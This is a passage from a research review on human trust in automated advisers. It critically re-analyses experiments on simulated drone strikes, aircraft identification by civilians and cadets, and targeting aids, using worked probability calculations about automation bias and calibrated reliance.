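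### Doubt, confidence and the reluctance to fire

People mostly changed their answers to follow the robot when they were unsure. The experimenters had pretested the task to make it hard but not impossible, and average confidence in a first answer was about 55 out of 100 in both experiments. When the robot disagreed with students in Experiment 1, their confidence had been 66 for the answers they kept and 49 for those they changed. For the online participants, the ratings were 67 and 50.

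When the robot agreed, confidence rose by 16 points in both experiments. Because the robot's agreement was random, people became more confident without becoming more accurate, a harm that accuracy scores don't measure. People who kept their answer when the robot disagreed lost about nine points of confidence in Experiment 1 and eight in Experiment 2.

In both experiments, participants were less willing to reverse an answer of "ally" than one of "enemy", and the difference was larger for the decision to fire than for the identification. Holbrook and colleagues interpret this as reluctance to kill even in a simulation, and suggest that people may resist bad advice to do harm more than bad advice to refrain from it. The instructions presented both errors as deadly, but participants apparently thought killing civilians was worse than sparing enemies. Someone with that view should require more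 evidence before firing, regardless of its source.

### Was it overtrust?

Holbrook and colleagues conclude that people are strongly inclined to "overtrust" unreliable AI. With hindsight, the participants clearly relied on the robot too much, and anyone who knew how rarely its disagreements were right would have kept every answer. The robot disagreed regardless of the truth, so when it disagreed in Experiment 1, it was right only 28% of the time, which was how often the participants were wrong.

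The participants didn't know it. Suppose that one of them is right 72% of the time and expects the robot to be right 90% of the time, slightly less than the Fort Sill students expected of their detector. By the disagreement formula, she should think that the robot's chance of being right when it contradicts her is

(0.90 × 0.28) / (0.90 × 0.28 + 0.72 × 0.10) ≈ 0.78

She should therefore usually switch, except when she feels especially sure of her answer. If she thinks an answer has a 95% chance of being right, the robot has only a 32% chance of being right when it disagrees, and she should keep her answer. The participants behaved in roughly this way, keeping the answers they were surer of and changing the others.

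People in Experiment 2 thought the robot was better at the task than they were. On a scale from 1 ("terrible") to 5 ("perfect"), they rated its ability at 3.78 on average and their own at 2.85. A rational person who believed this would also have switched in most disagreements, so any mistake they made was in the belief itself.

Participants had some reason to expect the robot to be competent, since researchers had introduced it as a partner that would help them. Nobody had shown them that it worked, and one could argue that nobody should stake lives on a machine without such evidence. But the alternative was to rely on a memory they were unsure of, and the instructions left them no safe option.

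The confidence ratings also suggest that their trust was fairly mild. In Experiment 1, students who switched to the robot's answer were no more confident in it (48) than they had been in their own (49). In Experiment 2, confidence rose by only four points after a switch. Someone who expected 90% accuracy should have become much more confident. A high reversal rate does not show strong trust, because with only two possible answers, a person who trusts the robot slightly more than their own memory will switch just as someone who trusts it strongly would.

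### How little twelve trials could teach

Holbrook and colleagues find the switching remarkable because the robot said it was fallible and then contradicted participants half of the time, a rate that might have led them to infer that it was faulty.

The admission told them very little. An aid that is right 90% of the time is fallible, and so is one that guesses.

Frequent disagreement is a better warning, but a weak one over so few trials. Pescetelli and Yeung (2018), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, give the formula for how often two independent judges agree if one is right with probability *a* and the other with probability *b*:

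P(agreement) = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

A participant who is right 72% of the time would agree with a guessing robot on 50% of trials and with a 90% accurate robot on about 68%. Even a perfect robot would agree with her on only 72%, because it would contradict her whenever she was wrong. The 90% accurate robot would therefore contradict her about four times in 12 trials, and she saw six contradictions.

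The probability of exactly six agreements in 12 trials is 22.6% with the guessing robot and 10.2% with the 90% robot, so this result is only about 2.2 times as likely with the guessing robot. If she began by thinking a 90% robot three times as likely as a guessing one, she should still think it about 1.4 times as likely after all 12 trials. She would then expect the robot to be right 73% of the time, which is still slightly above her own accuracy. She also had to make nearly all her decisions with less evidence than this.

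The online participants had even less evidence of how accurate the robot was. They were right 65% of the time, so six agreements in 12 were only about 1.4 times as likely from a guessing robot as from one that was 90% accurate. People who find a task harder can learn less about an aid by comparing its answers with their own. In both experiments, the robot also agreed with everyone on a practice trial, which was slight evidence that it was accurate.

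At this rate, a person who is right 72% of the time would need about 45 trials before their disagreements with the robot favored the hypothesis that it was guessing over the hypothesis that it was 90% accurate by 20 to 1. With outcome feedback, 12 trials would have been more than enough, because a guessing robot is about 460 times as likely as a 90% accurate one to be right on exactly six of them.

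Feedback on real strikes may be missing or biased. Holbrook and colleagues mention that officials may assume the people killed were combatants unless someone proves otherwise. If so, officials would record many of an aid's false alarms as hits.

### Agreement as a substitute for feedback

People use agreement to judge an adviser when they have no other basis for judging. Pescetelli and Yeung showed 46 volunteers two boxes of dots for 160 milliseconds and asked which box held more. The volunteers then heard the opinion of one of four virtual advisers with human faces and voices. Two of the advisers were right 80% of the time and the other two 60%. Half of the volunteers heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and the others got no feedback on individual answers. Each volunteer heard each adviser about 100 times.

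Even without feedback, volunteers changed their answers and confidence more in response to the accurate advisers. They also rated those advisers as more trustworthy, but the difference was too small to be statistically reliable in the no-feedback group alone.

A second experiment separated agreement from accuracy. One adviser was right 60% of the time but agreed with the volunteer on 80% of trials, because it tended to repeat the volunteer's mistakes. Another was right 80% of the time but agreed on only 60% of trials. Without feedback, trust ratings followed agreement and showed no effect of accuracy. An AI system that has learned from human judgments could gain undeserved trust in the same way, since it may make the same mistakes as its users and so agree with them when they are wrong.

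Agreement can also lead people to underrate a good aid. If the participant who was 72% accurate took the robot's rate of agreement with her as its accuracy, she would estimate that a 90% accurate robot was only 68% accurate, less accurate than she was, and stop deferring to it. She could never learn this way that an independent aid was more accurate than she was. Pescetelli and Yeung propose that people avoid this error by giving more weight to agreement and disagreement on answers they feel sure of. When she is 95% sure, a single contradiction is about 3.6 times as likely from a guessing robot as from a 90% accurate one. When she is 55% sure, it is only 1.1 times as likely, so it gives her almost no evidence about the robot's accuracy.

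Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, tested this idea with a machine. They asked 301 online workers to predict whether people at speed-dating events wanted to see their dates again. On the first 20 cases, chosen because people tend to feel sure about them, each worker saw the predictions of one of three models. All three were right 70% of the time, but one matched most people's answers on 40% of cases, another on 70% and the third on 100%.

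The workers then judged ten harder cases, on which all the models made the same predictions. Those who had seen the model that agreed with them most switched to its answers more often than those who had seen the one that agreed least, whether the model was right or wrong. In a second experiment, with 466 workers, Lu and Yin revealed after the first 20 cases that the model had been right on either 50% or 80% of them. How much workers relied on the model then depended on that figure, and how often it had agreed with them earlier no longer had a significant effect.

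This may explain why six contradictions did not deter the drone operators. In Lu and Yin's study, the model's predictions contradicted workers on cases where they felt sure. Most of the drone operators' answers were closer to guesses, so they had little reason to distrust the robot when it contradicted them.

### Intelligent or humanlike

Participants had no record of the robot's accuracy, so they may have relied on their impression of it. After the last trial, they rated its intelligence on five-point scales between pairs of words such as "incompetent" and "competent". The average rating was about 4. In both experiments, people who rated the robot as more intelligent had switched to its answers more often and had gained more confidence when it agreed with them.

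Holbrook and colleagues infer that people switched at least partly because they thought the robot competent, not just to conform. But the students rated the robot's intelligence after making their decisions, so they had a motive to give ratings that justified having followed or overruled it. The Fort Sill experimenters avoided this problem by asking participants to estimate the aid's errors before the first slide.

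The comparison of robots is better evidence against mere conformity. The humanoid robot moved its face and body and commented on people's choices, with remarks such as "Thank you for changing your mind", which might have shamed people into agreeing. Experiment 2 compared it with two robots that looked like a box with cameras. One made the same remarks as the humanoid, and the other gave its verdicts in a text box without comment. People reversed 67.9% of their answers when the humanoid disagreed, 68.9% when the talking box did, and 65.1% when the silent box did. Talking added three or four points and a human shape added nothing to that, so most of the switching required no social pressure beyond a line of text.

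In Experiment 1, students who sat across from the life-sized robot weren't measurably more likely to follow its advice than those who saw the projection, though they rated it as slightly more intelligent (4.09 compared with 3.86).

Holbrook's laboratory has since reported larger effects of appearance in virtual-reality emergencies. According to *How I AI*, a UC Merced profile of the laboratory, people in simulated fires and shootings were significantly more likely to follow humanoid robots than mechanical-looking ones. In one study, more than half of the participants delayed their escape because a robot told them to stay. A university profile is weak evidence, but the contrast fits the 2024 paper's suggestion that people look for a match between the machine and the job. A face adds little to a machine's credibility at sorting photographs, but may add more when the machine gives instructions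 in an emergency.

### The missing groups

Every robot in both experiments gave random advice, so the results could show people trusting a bad aid too much but not rejecting a good one. The behavior that looks like dangerous overtrust here would have been mild underreliance if the robot had been right 90% of the time. If the students in Experiment 1 had worked with such a robot and still given up 53% of their right answers and 72% of their wrong ones when it disagreed, they would have got about 86% of trials right, 14 points better than working alone and four points short of always following the robot.

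The experimenters also did not tell any group how accurate the robot was. If people had kept switching after learning that it was right half the time, the case for an irrational pull toward machines would be much stronger. Lu and Yin's second experiment suggests that knowing the robot's accuracy would have changed their behavior, though that experiment used a task that did not involve life-or-death decisions.

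The experiments had no group that answered twice without advice. Some people would probably have changed an uncertain answer anyway, and the trials in which the adviser agreed can't show how many, because agreement encourages people to keep their answers. The experiments also had no human adviser for comparison, so they can't show whether people changed their answers because the adviser was a machine. Every participant heard that the final decision was theirs, so the effect of that reminder is unknown. Later experiments varied accountability directly.

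None of the participants took part as soldiers. The task tested memory for symbols, and Holbrook and colleagues say it does not resemble real military target identification. A trained analyst looks for evidence in the image itself and can often look at it again. The researchers call for studies with military, police and medical personnel, and *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) has since compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public on a different task. No independent team appears to have repeated the drone experiments, so the only replication is Experiment 2.

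Holbrook and colleagues suggest two possible remedies, making people deliberate before they see the advice or showing it only on request. Their participants had answered and rated their confidence before the robot gave its advice, so a first answer alone is evidently not enough deliberation.

The group's later conference paper, *Human-Aligned AI Must Counter Overtrust* (2025), proposes that AI agents estimate how much people overtrust them and counter that overtrust where necessary. An agent could do this only with a good estimate of its own accuracy, and it could then simply display that estimate. Without one, discouraging trust would protect people whose robot gives random advice, but it would leave people whose robot is 90% accurate to rely on their own judgment, which is 72% accurate.

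## Identifying aircraft when the aid is described only in words

The drone operators knew only that their robot could make mistakes. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave people slightly more information, a sentence about how much testing their adviser had undergone. They also presented half of the advice as coming from a human analyst, a comparison that the drone experiments lacked.

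About 9,000 adults took part, 1,000 in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples were representative of all adults, except in China and Russia, where they covered only city dwellers.

### Friend or enemy

Participants learned to tell their own country's military aircraft from an adversary's by the taper of the wings and the shape of the wing tips and tail. They practiced on five clear images with no time limit and found out each time whether they were right. Ten test rounds followed. In the first five, they had 10 seconds and could see part of every feature. In the last five, they had 7 seconds and one feature was completely hidden.

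After each first answer, a "team member", either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, identified the aircraft, and the participant could keep or change their answer. In about one round in nine there was no advice, and the first answer stood. Participants read either that the adviser "has undergone extensive testing and training to identify airplanes under these conditions" or that it was "still undergoing testing and being trained" to do so. The experimenters randomly chose the adviser, the description and whether the advice was correct, so about half of the advice was wrong under either description.

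People changed their answer in 23% of all rounds with advice, including those in which the adviser agreed with them. Random advice contradicts people half of the time. If nearly everyone kept an answer that the adviser had confirmed, as the drone operators did, people reversed their answer in about 45% of disagreements, compared with 58% and 67% in the two drone experiments.

Whether the adviser was a human or a machine made little difference. People switched more often for the human when the adviser had been extensively tested, and more often for the AI when it was still in testing. One regression shows 4.5 points more switching with an AI adviser than without an AI adviser, but its comparison group includes the rounds with no advice, in which nobody could switch. Including those rounds would by itself produce a gap of more than four points.

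The description made little difference either. People switched 1.7 percentage points more often for a tested AI than for one still in testing, and 1.6 points more often for a tested human. With 80,000 answers, even differences this small are statistically reliable.

### Practice scores and self-confidence

The description mattered more to people who had done well in practice. Those who got all five practice aircraft right switched in about 20% of rounds with a tested AI and 16% with one still in testing. Those who got none right switched in over 25% of rounds with an AI, regardless of how the experimenters described it. With a tested human analyst, however, people switched in about 24% of rounds whatever their practice score.

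Horowitz and Kahn treat the practice score as a measure of self-confidence, since people learned from the feedback how good they were. But the score was a poor guide to skill. The average was 2.65 out of 5, and guessing would give 2.5. If everyone had been equally skilled, chance alone would have produced a standard deviation of about 1.12, and the actual figure was 1.21. Most of the variation in scores was therefore luck. By this estimate, someone with a perfect score could expect to get only about six in ten further practice aircraft right.

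So some people became less willing to take advice because they had guessed well five times. This did them no harm because the advice was random, but with a good adviser it would have led to underreliance.

### The claimed curve

Horowitz and Kahn mainly wanted to test a theory about how knowledge of AI affects reliance on it. They expected people who know nothing about AI to show *algorithm aversion*, which they define as choosing one's own judgment over an algorithm's despite evidence for the algorithm. They expected people who know a little to show automation bias, relying on AI more than its reliability warrants. Their reasoning draws on the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of people with little skill to overrate their ability, and on later work about beginners who become overconfident after a little learning. They expected people who know a lot to rely on AI about the right amount.

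The researchers measured this background with an index from 0 to 1. Familiarity with AI, such as having heard or read about it, made up two fifths of the index. Experience made up another two fifths and covered programming and using applications that the person recognized as AI. The last fifth came from two quiz questions, which only 25 of 9,016 people answered fully correctly.

The predicted switching rate with an AI adviser was 20% for people with the lowest index, rose to 25% as the index increased, and then fell to 16% for people with the highest. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that the theory is right in predicting slight aversion, then automation bias, then a leveling off.

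The switching rates don't support those labels. People who switched 20% of the time are called averse, while those who switched 16% of the time, and so followed the AI even less, are called well balanced. Both definitions compare a person's reliance with the aid's reliability, but a switching rate leaves out the aid's reliability and counts switches to right and wrong advice alike.

The final fall to 16% also lies beyond the data. It is the curve's value at an index of 1, but nobody scored above 0.86. At that score, the published coefficients give about 19%, nearly the same as at the bottom. They put the peak at about 0.42, which is higher than at least three quarters of the participants scored, so for most of the sample more background simply went with more switching. (The raw averages, without statistical controls, peak earlier, near the average score of 0.23.)

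Better evidence that knowing about AI helps comes from people who had scored below 60% during practice. Horowitz and Kahn found that when these people switched to the adviser's answer, the share of switches that corrected an error rather than creating one rose from about 50% among those with the least AI background to nearly 70% among those with the most. People who knew more about AI may have been better at choosing which advice to take, but they may also have been more careful in general, and few people had a high index.

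Overconfidence about one's understanding of AI may increase reliance on it, but overconfidence about one's ability at the task can reduce reliance. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) cites an experiment with 249 people in which those who overestimated their own competence tended to rely on AI too little. Horowitz and Kahn did not directly measure either kind of overconfidence.

### Cadets and civilians

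Kahn and Horowitz repeated the experiment in May 2025 with Laura Resnick Samotin of the US Military Academy at West Point, which trains army officers. They invited 529 cadets from a compulsory course in international relations, and 236 completed the survey. *What is Human in Judgment?* compares these cadets with 702 people from the original nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

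The groups differed before they received any advice. The cadets correctly identified 77% of the practice aircraft, and the civilians 52%. The cadets knew more about AI but were more skeptical of its accuracy. Slightly more cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is, on balance, more accurate than humans, while among the civilians the share who agreed was 27 percentage points higher than the share who disagreed.

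These differences are large enough to justify different responses to the same adviser. Suppose a cadet and a civilian both think the AI is right 70% of the time, and each is as accurate in the test as their group was in practice. By the disagreement formula, the AI has a 68% chance of being right when it contradicts the civilian, who should therefore switch, but only a 41% chance when it contradicts the cadet, who should not.

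Cadets switched less often than civilians, in 14% of rounds with advice compared with 23%. Elsewhere the article gives 6.5% and 11.6%. These lower figures may have a different denominator, since the civilians' rates for AI and human advice, 12.1% and 11.1%, add up to 23%. By either set of figures, cadets switched about half to three fifths as often as civilians.

### Wrong advice and right advice

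The researchers measured automation bias by counting how often participants switched to wrong AI advice in the five easier rounds. They excluded the harder rounds because nobody could fully check the advice against the image. Civilians switched to a wrong answer in 143 of 1,592 rounds with AI advice (9.0%), and cadets did so in 20 of 516 (3.9%).

Those totals appear to include the rounds in which the AI was right and so could not mislead anyone. A regression restricted to rounds with wrong advice gives rates about twice as high, 18.2% for civilians and 8.3% for cadets. The regression adjusts for AI background, trust in AI, practice score, age and sex.

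The researchers measured algorithm aversion as a failure to follow correct advice, and reported it in 45.1% of rounds for civilians and 44.4% for cadets. These figures can hardly support their conclusion that both groups were much more likely to reject correct advice than to accept wrong advice. The AI was right in only about half of the rounds, so 44.4% of all rounds is nearly nine tenths of the correct advice. To reject that much, the cadets would have had to start with the wrong answer for nearly nine aircraft in ten, but in practice they had been wrong about only 23%. The count almost certainly includes people who agreed with the AI from the start and kept their correct answer.

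If so, subtracting these counts from the number of rounds with correct advice gives a rough estimate of how often people switched to a correct answer.

| Easier rounds with AI advice | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| All rounds | 1,592 | 516 |
| Switched to wrong advice | 143 | 20 |
| Switched to right advice (estimate) | about 80 | about 30 |

On this estimate, most of the civilians' switches made their answers worse, while the cadets' switches helped more often than they hurt. That would be a better result for the cadets than the researchers claim, because it would mean they were better at telling good advice from bad, not just more stubborn. But the estimate assumes the AI was right in exactly half of the rounds, and chance could easily shift the cadets' figure by ten rounds or more, enough to erase the difference between their 30 and 20.

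An exact count would be useful because rejecting correct advice can be as deadly as following wrong advice. The researchers cite the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They say the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification.

### Was it the training?

The researchers suggest that military education and exposure to AI made the cadets less prone to automation bias, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. Their regression gives little support to the part about AI, because being a cadet was the only significant predictor of following wrong advice. However, the regression tested only for a steady rise or fall with AI background, not for a curve.

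Military training may explain the difference, but the two groups also differed in other ways. The civilians took the survey in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and came from nine countries. The cadets took it three years later and may have tried harder because their course director had asked them to take it. The civilians' practice score of 52% suggests that many of them had not understood the task or were not paying attention. The regression adjusts for that score, but five practice rounds are too few to measure either problem well.

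### What "extensively tested" is worth

By the article's lower count, cadets switched in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was described as extensively tested and in 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. Civilians switched at almost the same rate in both cases, 11.7% and 11.4%. The researchers credit the cadets with "justified confidence", meaning that their expectations of a system match its real accuracy.

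In this experiment, however, the confidence was unjustified, because advisers of both descriptions were right half of the time. The cadets couldn't have known that, and outside an experiment the phrase does carry some information, because organizations tend to drop systems that fail their tests badly. But it describes only how much a system was tested, and extensive testing may have shown that the system is right 60% of the time.

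Good test results may not carry over to the field. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) points out that testers can check only a limited number of cases, while a system in use will encounter others. In the aircraft experiment, the words "under these conditions" partly address that worry for users who believe them.

Suppose people take "extensively tested" to mean 90% accurate and "still undergoing testing" to mean 60% accurate. The table shows how confident they should then be that the adviser is right when it contradicts them.

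| Person's own accuracy | Adviser "extensively tested" (taken as 90%) | Adviser "still undergoing testing" (taken as 60%) |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 89% | 58% |
| 77% | 73% | 31% |
| 95% | 32% | 7% |

The description should change the decision only for the person in the middle row, whose own accuracy lies between the two figures. The person who is right 52% of the time should follow either adviser, and the one who is right 95% of the time should follow neither. This fits the finding that the cadets and the people with perfect practice scores responded to the description, while the civilians didn't. It also fits Spain and Bliss's radar study, in which the label mattered only when the images were poor.

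The cadets responded to the descriptions far less than the table implies they should have. If they had taken the two descriptions to mean 90% and 60% accuracy, they would have given way in nearly every disagreement with the tested adviser and in almost none with the other. They seem to have treated the descriptions as weak evidence.

That caution limits the damage from a misleading description. If a cadet who is right 77% of the time always defers to a "tested" aid that is really 60% accurate, their accuracy drops by 17 points. If the cadet ignores an aid that is still in testing but is 90% accurate, they miss a 13-point gain. The testers could prevent both errors by passing on the accuracy they had measured.

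Other studies of verbal descriptions have had mixed results. Tausch and colleagues asked 520 people to imagine investing an inheritance through an automated adviser. Some read that an agency had certified it, and others that a mathematical proof guaranteed it would consider their preferences. Neither description had much effect on trust, but learning whether the investment had succeeded did. Pearson, Geden and Mayhorn (2019), in *Who's the real expert here?*, found a larger effect when people chose a route for a military convoy with advice from both a human and a machine. They trusted the human more, unless the machine's credentials were far better.

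A favorable description can also backfire once the aid makes mistakes. In *Effects of Information Source, Pedigree and Reliability on Operators' Utilization*, Madhavan (2005) had people screen luggage with advisers labeled "expert" or "novice". Participants relied more on a "novice" machine than on a "novice" human, but after an "expert" machine made errors, they relied on it less than on an "expert" human.

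### From a survey to an air-defense crew

The cadets' wrong answers in the survey harmed nobody, and they earned course credit for finishing, whether or not they were right. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments that suggest how stakes affect the use of advice. Participants could decline to answer, but those with access to AI advice almost never did, even though the advice was usually wrong. When the experimenters rewarded accuracy, people sought advice less, declined somewhat more often and gave more accurate answers, but they still declined far less often than people without AI. People would therefore probably follow wrong advice less often if the stakes were real, but they would still sometimes follow it. This inference is limited because a reward for correct answers is very different from the stakes in combat.

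Participants in the aircraft experiments could not decline to answer, though "I can't tell" may have been the right answer with one feature completely hidden. A crew with time to wait or look again would not have to guess.

The cadets identified aircraft differently from the general public, although Horowitz and Kahn had defended their use of civilians on the grounds that fairly junior personnel do this work and that there was no reason to expect civilians to do it differently. The cadets may not represent serving operators any better, since they were students with an average age under 23, and more than half of those invited did not complete the survey. The researchers call for studies of sergeants and other non-commissioned officers, other branches of the military, and officers later in their careers.

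Experience may not protect those groups. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) examine air-defense incidents in the US Army and Navy and warn that automation bias can lead otherwise knowledgeable users into obvious errors. Standing procedures may also require a crew to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants. However, an operator who has used the same system for months has seen it succeed and fail, and need not depend on someone else's description of it.

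## Learning an aid's accuracy by using it: targeting and baggage screening

Users who aren't told an aid's accuracy could in principle estimate it from how often its advice turns out to be right. They would need to notice enough of the aid's errors, and its accuracy would have to stay the same after they formed their estimate. Parasuraman, de Visser and colleagues (2012), in *Dopamine Beta Hydroxylase Genotype Identifies Individuals Less Susceptible to Bias*, gave 100 young adults an aid that became less accurate without warning.

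### Fifty right answers in a row

The participants saw a map with enemy units, friendly units and a headquarters. They had 10 seconds to pick the most dangerous enemy and the artillery unit that should attack it, following rules about the distances between them. The aid recommended a pairing, such as "E2-A3". Before answering, participants could click a button to see the relevant distances and check the recommendation against the rules.

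Participants worked through 50 maps alone, then 50 with an aid that was always right, then 200 with an aid that was right 80% of the time. The experimenters told them beforehand only that the recommendations were highly but not perfectly reliable. The paper mentions no feedback after individual maps.

While the aid was always right, hardly anyone clicked the button. This was reasonable for people who had noticed no errors. An aid that is right 80% of the time has about one chance in 70,000 of getting 50 maps right in a row, and a 90% aid has about one in 200. Someone who initially thought every accuracy from 0 to 100% equally likely should expect 98% after such a run. The participants' conclusion was right for the first 50 maps but not for the next 200, when the aid was no longer always right.

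The experimenters had selected two groups of 50 people by their variants of a gene that affects the balance of dopamine and norepinephrine, two chemical messengers in the brain. The variants lead to low or high activity of an enzyme. The table shows the percentage of correct decisions in each group.

| | Low-enzyme group | High-enzyme group |
|---|---|---|
| Without the aid | 83.9% | 82.5% |
| Aid always right | 94.0% | 93.6% |
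| 80% aid, when its advice was right | 90.8% | 90.6% |
| 80% aid, when its advice was wrong | 86.5% | 75.4% |
| 80% aid, all maps | 89.9% | 87.6% |

When the advice was wrong, the low-enzyme group erred on 13.5% of maps and the high-enzyme group on 24.6%. These figures are upper limits on how often people followed wrong advice, since they could also err by choosing another pairing or running out of time. Parasuraman and colleagues measure automation bias as the drop in accuracy from right advice to wrong advice. Compared with working alone, the high-enzyme group was only seven points less accurate with wrong advice, and the low-enzyme group was slightly more accurate.

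Both groups rarely checked correct advice, but the low-enzyme group checked wrong advice more than twice as often as the other group. Nothing on the screen marked the bad recommendations, so people who checked them more often must have already noticed something odd on the map. The button helped only people who were still looking at the map closely enough to become suspicious.

Participants made more errors on maps where the aid was right (about 15 out of 160 per person) than on maps where it was wrong (five to ten out of 40). Some of the 15 were probably slips or late answers, but accepting the aid's recommendation would have prevented them. Even so, people and aid together did better than either alone. Practice may explain part of that gain, because everyone did the unaided maps first.

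The experiment can't show whether the error-free start made people more trusting later, because no group began with the 80% aid. The genetic result is also tentative, because small studies of single genes have often failed to replicate. Parasuraman and colleagues ask for a replication, preferably in a larger sample, before anyone uses the gene to select or train operators. They suspect the gene acts through working memory, which they did not measure in these participants.

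### How many errors it takes to tell 90% from 80%

Suppose a user learns after every decision whether the aid was right, and wants to know whether its accuracy is 90% or 80%. An error is twice as likely from the 80% aid, so each error doubles the odds that this is the aid she has. A correct answer is slightly more likely from the 90% aid and multiplies those odds by 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89. If she began by thinking the two equally likely, then

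odds that the aid is 80% rather than 90% accurate = 2^(errors) × (8/9)^(correct answers)

When a user is trying to tell whether an aid is 80% or 90% accurate, about six correct answers offset the evidence from one error. If she starts at even odds, five errors in a row would make the odds 32 to 1 that the aid is 80% accurate, but even an 80% aid rarely makes five in a row. If it errs at its usual rate of one in five, she would reach odds of 20 to 1 after about 67 decisions, including 13 or 14 errors. If the aid is 90% accurate, she would need about 82 decisions, including about eight errors, to reach 20 to 1 odds in favor of 90%. Telling a 90% aid from a 60% aid with the same confidence takes only about 10 to 13 decisions.

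Users form first impressions on much less evidence. With an 80% aid, 38% of users would see at most one error in the first ten decisions, a record at least as good as a 90% aid's average. About 7% of people with a 90% aid would see three or more errors in those ten decisions and could easily think it was a poor aid. Users who keep counting errors will correct either impression within about a hundred decisions.

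### How people update their estimates

People don't learn an aid's accuracy by simply counting how often it is right. Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, reanalyzed three experiments in which 240 students classified ships with an automated adviser. After each ship, the students learned the correct answer and estimated the probability that the adviser's next answer would be right. In most sessions, the adviser's accuracy changed without warning, for example from 95% to 55% and back. In one experiment, the experimenters told the students at the start that the adviser had been right 90% of the time in the past, but they gave no figure in the other two.

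The estimates moved toward the true accuracy, but lagged behind it and never fully reached it. The adviser's most recent answer had a large effect. Strickland and colleagues compared several models of learning, most of which update an estimate in some way after each outcome. The simplest of these is the delta rule:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 1 if the adviser was right and 0 if it was wrong, and α is the learning rate. In the model that fit best in seven of the eight conditions, a person keeps two such estimates, one that updates slowly and one that updates quickly. She normally reports the slow one, but switches to the fast one when the two differ enough to suggest that the adviser has changed.

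In one group, the average learning rates were 0.03 for the slow estimate and 0.35 for the fast one, and people switched from the slow estimate to the fast one when the two differed by more than 0.30. Suppose someone with these values thinks an adviser is 90% accurate. After one error, her slow estimate is 87% and her fast one is 59%. The gap is less than 30 percentage points, so she reports 87%. After a second error in a row, the estimates are 85% and 38%, and she reports 38%. If the adviser's next answer is right, the gap falls below 30 points again and she goes back to her slow estimate, which is 85%.

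An adviser that is 90% accurate makes two errors in a row about once in a hundred decisions. Someone who acted on her reported estimate would then reject its next piece of advice, even though that advice was still 90% likely to be right. The quick adjustment that causes this mistake also lets her respond when the adviser's accuracy really changes. With the slow rate alone, she would need about 23 decisions to move her estimate halfway to a new true value, while with the fast rate alone, her estimate for an adviser that was steadily 75% accurate would typically be off by 20 points.

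These are group averages, and different models fit different students. The model's starting values averaged about 69% for students who were given no accuracy figure and about 80% for those who had read that the adviser was 90% accurate, so the second group seem to have discounted the stated figure. The response slider started at 50%, which may have lowered the first estimates.

The model describes the students' percentage estimates, not whether they took the advice. Cooper, Lim and colleagues, in *Trust in AI is dynamically updated based on users' expectations* (2025), connected the two in an online experiment on detecting deepfakes. They modeled trust as changing over the session according to what people expect of the AI's ability, and found that this trust influenced how willing people were to agree with its advice. The advice improved detection. Some participants saw it with the material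 and others only after a first evaluation, a comparison the Fort Sill experiments did not make. The timing did not affect performance.

*Effect of AI Performance, Perceived Risk, and Trust on Human Dependence* (2025) reports an experiment in which 400 people used deepfake detectors of varying performance. Their dependence on the detector varied with the risk they perceived as well as with its performance.

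### All or nothing

With more practice, people may stop examining individual cases and settle on a fixed policy. Schuler and Yang, in *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, had 41 students operate a simulated surveillance drone for 100 10-second trials. The students had to keep a drifting circle centered with a joystick and report any human figure in a set of four photographs. They could see only one task's display at a time, and switching took half a second. An aid announced "danger" or "safe". Nobody told the students how accurate it was, but they saw their results after every trial.

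The aid was right on 80 of the 100 trials. Its alarms were right 70% of the time and its "safe" messages 84% of the time. Schuler and Yang measured how often students acted on an alarm without looking at the photographs ("blind compliance") and how often they accepted a "safe" message without looking ("blind reliance").

| Trials | Blind compliance with alarms | Blind reliance on "safe" | Detection score | Tracking score |
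|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–25 | 29% | 44% | 102 | 156 |
| 26–50 | 42% | 57% | 99 | 182 |
| 51–75 | 53% | 63% | 100 | 200 |
| 76–100 | 54% | 65% | 99 | 202 |

The students became more willing to follow the aid blindly and spent the time they saved on the joystick. They detected threats no better at the end than at the start.

On average, the share of advice that participants followed seemed to be moving toward the share that was right, as if they were matching the two, but few individuals did this. By the last quarter, about 16 of the 41 blindly followed more than 90% of alarms, and about 15 blindly followed fewer than 10%. For "safe" messages, the numbers were 20 and 6. An average can therefore look calibrated when hardly anyone is near it. The same may be true of the screeners in CASRA's simulation, who on average acted on alarms about as often as the alarms were real.

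Matching would have been a poor policy anyway for someone who could not look at the photographs. If 70% of alarms are right, acting on a random 70% of them gives the correct response 58% of the time, while acting on all of them gives it 70% of the time.

A student who looked at the photographs after every alarm was still using the alarm as a reason to look, so Schuler and Yang's term for refusing to follow alarms blindly, "extreme disuse", is misleading. The scoring also made both blind compliance and looking sensible. A correct rejection earned five points, a hit earned up to five, with fewer points for slower responses, and any error earned nothing. If a student needs one second to report a threat blindly, and three seconds to look first and always get the answer right, blind compliance earns an average of 3.15 points per alarm and looking earns 3.95. Better tracking could make up this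 difference of 0.8 points, since each trial offered up to ten points for tracking. Looking after a "safe" message gains even less, about 0.55 points, which is consistent with more students having stopped looking after those messages.

At a checkpoint, by contrast, missing a weapon is far worse than spending a few seconds of attention. Schuler and Yang cite earlier experiments in which people who could not verify alarms were much more likely to follow all of them than people who could.

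### How far teams fall short of the best possible

If people use good aids poorly only because they don't know how accurate the aids are, telling them should solve the problem. Bartlett and McCarley told people their aid's accuracy in three experiments, in which 113 participants in all judged whether blue or orange dots were more common in an image. Participants read in the instructions that testing had shown the aid to be right 93% of the time and wrong 7% of the time, and they learned after every trial whether their own answer was correct.

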